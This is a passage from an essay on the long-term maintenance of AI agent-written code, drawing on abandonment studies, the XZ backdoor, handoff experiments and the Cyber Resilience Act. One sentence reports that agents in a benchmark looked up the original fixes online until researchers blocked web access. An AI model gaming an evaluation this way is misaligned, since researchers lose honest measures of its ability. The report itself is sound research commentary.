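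All these studies used public code. A company may test more thoroughly than a volunteer project, or have engineers who know the system well enough to correct an agent before merging its code. It may also have deadlines that lead people to approve whatever passes the tests. Google and other companies that report how much of their code is AI-generated could run the same analysis on their own repositories and publish the ratios without revealing any code. They could also publish the hours their staff spent on each repair, which public projects rarely record.

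Longer periods are easier to study because Git keeps the history. Anyone can return to the same 215 projects in 2029 and see what happened to code from 2025, as long as the projects are still available. Rahman and colleagues had already lost two projects by the time of their first study, one because it was no longer public and the other because its history had been rewritten.

Human code for comparison will become harder to find. The researchers examined 200 pull requests that AIDev attributes to people and estimated that about 5.5% showed signs of AI use that the dataset had missed. That code dates from the first half of 2025, and the share is surely higher now. Soon there may be few projects where researchers can safely assume that a person wrote the unlabelled code.

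The randomised experiment proposed earlier, on whether submitters understand their code, would avoid this problem. Its projects could also record how long each later repair took, who made it, and whether that person had submitted the original code. Three years of these records would show whether agents' code takes more time to maintain and whether the people who submitted it came back to help. The projects could also give some of the repairs to developers who had never seen the code, which would test people building on agents' work, a comparison missing from CodeThread.

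## Whether work can be maintained after its maker is gone

By 2029 Daniel Okafor may have changed jobs, lost interest in the date library or died. The maintainer would then be no better off than if she had dealt directly with an agent whose session had ended. Open-source projects have dealt with people leaving for decades, and their records show how often they succeed.

### Projects that lose their main developers

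A software project's "truck factor" is the smallest number of people whose loss, say in a truck accident, would put the project in serious trouble. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, estimated it from the histories of 1,932 popular GitHub projects. Their method scores how well each developer knows each file, based on who created it and who made most of the changes, and then finds the smallest group who are the main authors of at least half the files. In 57% of the projects, that group was one person.

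They counted a project as abandoned once everyone in the group had stopped contributing for at least a year, and as recovered if a new developer later did enough work to become a main author. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study with many smaller projects:

| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 of the most popular | 36,464 with at least 20 stars and 10 contributors |
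| Lost all their main developers at least once | 315 (16%) | 32,689 (90%) |
| Recovered, as a share of those | 128 (41%) | 8,849 (27%) |

About 10% of the popular projects, and 65% of the larger group, had lost all their main developers and found no replacement. Some small projects may no longer have been needed. But few of the popular ones were finished. Avelino and colleagues read the descriptions of the 187 that hadn't recovered and found only one listed as complete.

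One new developer was enough in 86% of the popular projects that recovered, and most of these developers arrived within a year. Avelino and colleagues surveyed them, and the 33 who replied most often said they took over because they used the software themselves. Their most common obstacle was lack of time, followed by difficulty getting permission to change the official code, sometimes because nobody was left to grant it.

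These results suggest that losing Ines Moreau is a much greater risk to the date library than losing Okafor. Okafor wrote one patch, and someone who knows the surrounding code can probably repair it without him. If Moreau leaves, there may be nobody to merge the repair.

Agents could also make the truck factor misleading, because the method assumes that people know the files they wrote. If three contributors submit agent-written files that they have barely read, the library's truck factor might rise from one to four without anyone new being able to run it. Duplicate names cause a similar error. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) matched the different names and email addresses that developers use across 190 million projects. The measured share of projects that depend on one person then rose from 90.15% to 96.48%. Many of these are presumably personal projects that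 nobody else needs, but in others, the apparent second developer was the first one using another address.

### A helpful contributor whom nobody knew

In the attack on XZ, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, the contributor instead stayed for years. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch in October 2021 and followed it with many useful ones. Lasse Collin maintained XZ as an unpaid hobby and had told users that his health limited what he could do. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about delays and pressed him to hand over the project. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 he published his first release.

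In February 2024 Jia Tan hid a back door in files that looked like test data. It would have let the attacker run any command remotely on affected computers. He put the script that activated it only in the packaged release, so anyone who read the public repository would have missed the script. Andres Freund, a developer from outside the project, found the back door about five weeks later.

Until then, Jia Tan had all three parts of continuity. He had used one name for more than two years, he knew the code well, and he answered his email. He also fixed real bugs in his own team's work. Judging contributors by how often they return to repair their patches would usually be sensible, but a project that did so would have rated him highly. When a testing tool began to report errors caused by the back door, he published a false fix and then gave an innocent-sounding reason for replacing the test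 files. He "suddenly disappeared" when the back door came to light, according to XZ's list of authors, which appears in a FreeBSD code review.

A maker who stays with a project can answer questions and make quick repairs for as long as they want to help. Their presence doesn't prove that their explanations are true or that they will stay once they are in trouble. For that, the project's members need to know who the maker is and have somebody else who can check the work.

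XZ still had a maintainer, Collin, after the backdoor was discovered. In *xz backdoor*, which he wrote as Larhzu, he explained that Jia Tan had created and signed the two infected releases, and that he had made every release signed with his own key. This told users which releases to distrust. Collin also reviewed the project's history commit by commit, in notes on the Tukaani website, and published clean releases two months after the discovery. He did this without help from the person who had written the code, but he had known XZ for well over a decade.

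### What a successor can learn from code and tests

A successor without Collin's knowledge has to rely on what the maker left behind. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested how well agents do this. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had agents make the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own.

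Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work. The gap grew to 14 points if all the tests for earlier changes also had to pass. But two-thirds of the agents' versions were already failing some of those tests before the later task began. When the inherited code passed them all and didn't already solve the next task, the disadvantage disappeared, and agents did 2.7 points better on their own work, with a plausible range from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

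This result is more hopeful than CodeThread's, where agents often did worse on rewritten code even though it had passed its tests. One possible reason is that the changes were small. The developers' versions typically altered 17 lines in one file, whereas CodeThread's agents rewrote functions that other code already relied on.

The agents never saw the tests that Pan and colleagues used for scoring, so they couldn't know which earlier behaviour they had broken. If a project keeps good tests, later agents can find this out. In the date library, tests would fail if a later agent broke the cache's ordinary behaviour. But the agent couldn't learn from them whether somebody had left out the expiry date on purpose, because nobody had written a test in which the time-zone rules change.

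### Whether session records help

Stored sessions might fill that gap. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an agent during 75 programming tasks and gave the unfinished work to another agent. Every successor received the code and the original task. Some also received a full transcript of the first agent's session, and others got notes made from it.

With the transcript, successors took 57% to 59% fewer steps than with the code alone. Notes reduced steps by 20% to 46%, although they typically added less than 3,000 characters to the successor's initial reading, compared with about 80,000 for the transcript. The effect on success rates was smaller. Transcripts raised them by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model, while notes clearly helped only one of the three models. Records were especially useful after the first agent had run a test, seen it fail and changed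 the code in response, since the code alone doesn't show what failed.

These successors took over tasks that somebody had just started, whereas a maintainer in 2029 would have a finished patch and a different question to answer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemDev-Bench*, came closer to the maintainer's situation by giving agents records of earlier tasks in the same project, some of them from changes made years before. They blocked web access because agents had otherwise looked up the original fixes.

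On 133 hard tasks, agents without records solved 35.3%, while agents using one of five memory systems, which store and select information from past sessions, solved up to 42.6%. On 50 easier tasks, agents without records solved 94%, and the average with memory fell slightly below that when the records included unrelated work. The researchers traced 115 failures to agents that followed an old solution without checking whether it still applied, most often by using it in the wrong part of the program.

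A maintainer could make the same mistake. If Okafor's log contained a good reason in 2026 for leaving out the expiry date, such as machines that couldn't fetch new rules, she would need to check whether any such machines were still in use in 2029.

Records can also help people find faults early. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers the log of the agent that had written the code. One agent had added a feature to cattrs, a library that converts data into Python objects, and had written in its log that developers' custom conversion rules would still work. A reviewer with the log tested that assumption and found that the new code ignored the rules.

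On average, reviewers found 23% of the known problems from the code alone, 26% with the full log, and 30% when software first organised the log into claims linked to their evidence. These percentages are approximate because a language model produced the list of problems by comparing the agents' code with a reference solution. A company that stores logs for accountability should probably also pay for a way to organise them.

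*Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (Guo, 2026) describes a system that links logs to commits and reconstructs decisions made over several sessions. Guo tested it on a young program of about 50,000 lines, whose logs still existed. None of these experiments gave the records to a human maintainer or used logs that had been stored for three years.

### A team of agents that maintains software

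Vercel, a web hosting company, already uses agents to maintain its AI SDK, a free toolkit for adding AI features to applications. By late June the project had more than 1,000 open issues (bug reports and requests) and almost 800 open pull requests. Grammel and Dodds (2026), in *Building a software factory for AI SDK*, describe what happened when a user asked in July for a way to exclude certain websites from searches:

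1. One agent read the request and labelled it as a new feature.
2. Another wrote a small program to confirm that the option didn't exist, and then a specification for it.
3. A third wrote the code, ran a real search with Wikipedia blocked, and opened a pull request with the result as evidence.
4. A review agent rated the risks as low or absent and approved the change.
5. Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, read the evidence and the code, and merged it.
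6. The agents then prepared the same change for two older versions of the toolkit. It didn't fit one of them, so an agent pushed a correction 17 minutes later. Grammel reviewed and merged both.

After about four weeks, the agents were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests the team merged. In July they accounted for over 75% of issue closures. Open issues fell from 1,022 to 844 by early August, and users of older versions got fixes the team had previously skipped as too much trouble.

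These agents don't need to remember earlier sessions. Vercel keeps their instructions, their tools and a set of test cases, and adds to these when an agent gets something wrong, so it can learn from a mistake after the session has ended. Human teams do much the same when they add a test after a bug, so that the team keeps the lesson when the programmer leaves. MacManus quotes a video in which Grammel says the team comes to trust "that particular agent configuration" once it has a record of fixing a certain kind of bug.

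Four weeks is too short to show how many of these changes will need repair, and closing an issue doesn't always solve the user's problem. Vercel also sells the hosting that its agents run on. More importantly, the toolkit's own developers were present throughout, knew what it was for, and could reject a change that worked but didn't belong. The results provide little evidence of how the same agents would do with an abandoned project.

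### Rebuilding instead of repairing

If agents can write a program quickly enough, a team might replace old code that nobody understands instead of repairing it. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) collects several recent examples. An employee of the database company Neon had an agent rebuild the company's web console in about half a day for around $100. Agents working for the developer Theo Browne translated the compiler for the TypeScript programming language into another language, and the result passes nearly all the official tests.

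These examples show that rebuilding has become easy, but not that it is easier than repair. The Neon console depends on a service that Neon's staff still run, and the TypeScript project had an unusually thorough set of tests to copy from. Adding an expiry date to the cache would take a few lines of code, so nobody would rebuild the date library for that.

Rebuilding makes more sense for a tangled program like the eye clinics' booking system, but somebody would still have to move the patients' records across and find out which odd features the staff relied on. Tests that never went above 9,000 patients wouldn't stop a new agent from making the same mistake with patient numbers. The firm that did the work could also become liable for the new version.

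A rebuilt program also needs upkeep. The web infrastructure company Cloudflare used agents to recreate Next.js, Vercel's free toolkit for building websites, under the name vinext. Bleasel reports that in vinext's first week, Vercel pointed out seven security flaws and the security firm Hacktron found 24, including one that leaked information between users. Cloudflare has since released version 1.0, and its agents follow changes to Next.js every day, so vinext still depends on the Next.js team to decide what to build and fix.

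Bleasel also points out that Anthropic bought Bun, a free program for running JavaScript, although it could have copied the code for nothing. He concludes that Anthropic paid for the people. It may also have wanted control of the project, but the purchase suggests that the company didn't think code and agents could fully replace the team.

Lamb, the DataFusion maintainer, writes that he knows of no valuable production system that agents build, check and maintain without substantial human review. He sees agents patch symptoms without fixing the cause, though he adds that people often do the same.

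Vercel's results don't contradict Lamb, since a person there reviews and merges every change. But his statement covers only what one experienced maintainer has heard of, and a company that let agents run an internal system unsupervised might not tell anyone. He also accepts that human review may eventually become unnecessary. For now, the best-documented agents work for people who understand the software, and a project that has lost those people can't assume that agents will replace them.

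### Foundations and paid maintainers

An organisation can look for new maintainers when the old ones leave. The Apache Software Foundation, for example, holds the names and official repositories of its projects, so a successor doesn't have to track down a missing owner for access. It also requires at least three members of a project's committee to approve each release. If a project can no longer find three, the foundation can retire it to its "Attic", where the code stays available but nobody maintains it. Apache doesn't pay people to write code, so it can't guarantee that a project will find new maintainers.

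Foundations that fund software can also become inactive. Avelino and colleagues describe the Point Cloud Library, a large project for processing 3D data that received money from a non-profit. The non-profit stopped updating its website and social media accounts in 2014, and all six of the project's main developers had left by mid-2015.

Companies can pay for upkeep, though sometimes they do so only after a disaster. Avelino and colleagues note that two-thirds of web servers relied on the encryption library OpenSSL while a single developer maintained it. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a fault in OpenSSL that exposed data on millions of sites. Technology companies then paid for two full-time developers through the Linux Foundation. Collin's funding after the XZ attack was less secure. He invites donations on his page through an account he opened in January 2025.

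A project that depends on one company faces a different risk, which is that the company may lose interest. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was the main early sponsor of the programming language Rust, but cut back sharply in 2020. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) compares what happened next with earlier trends and finds no significant increase in developers leaving or projects being abandoned. The cuts may still have done damage, because developers can stay but do less. But Rust already had many contributors outside Mozilla, and several large companies helped set up a foundation for it within months. A library with one paid maintainer would have had much less support after losing its sponsor.

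### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to do some upkeep, whether an employee or an agent wrote the code. A manufacturer must decide how long it will support each product, based on how long people can expect to use it. The period must be at least five years, unless the product will be in use for less time. During that period, the manufacturer must deal with security flaws in the product, including those in free libraries it built in.

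Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

The Act also places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, in some cases, report exploited flaws. It doesn't have to promise a support period, and the authorities can't fine it under the Act. Volunteers who publish code without making a business of it have none of these duties.

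A foundation that took in the date library would therefore have to give people a sensible way to report a security flaw, but it wouldn't have to fix the flaw. A company that sold payroll software containing the library would have to deal with the flaw in its own product, tell the library's maintainers about it, and share any fix it had written. This division is fair because the company earns money from the library and the volunteers don't.

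A support period also can't keep a company in business. A manufacturer that can't meet its duties because it is about to close has to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but it doesn't have to find anyone to take over. The company in Vilnius sold its booking system in March 2027, nine months too early for this rule to apply unless somebody substantially changed the system later. If it had sold the system a year later, the clinics should have received a warning in 2029, giving them two years to find another firm to maintain the software before patient number 32,768 arrived.
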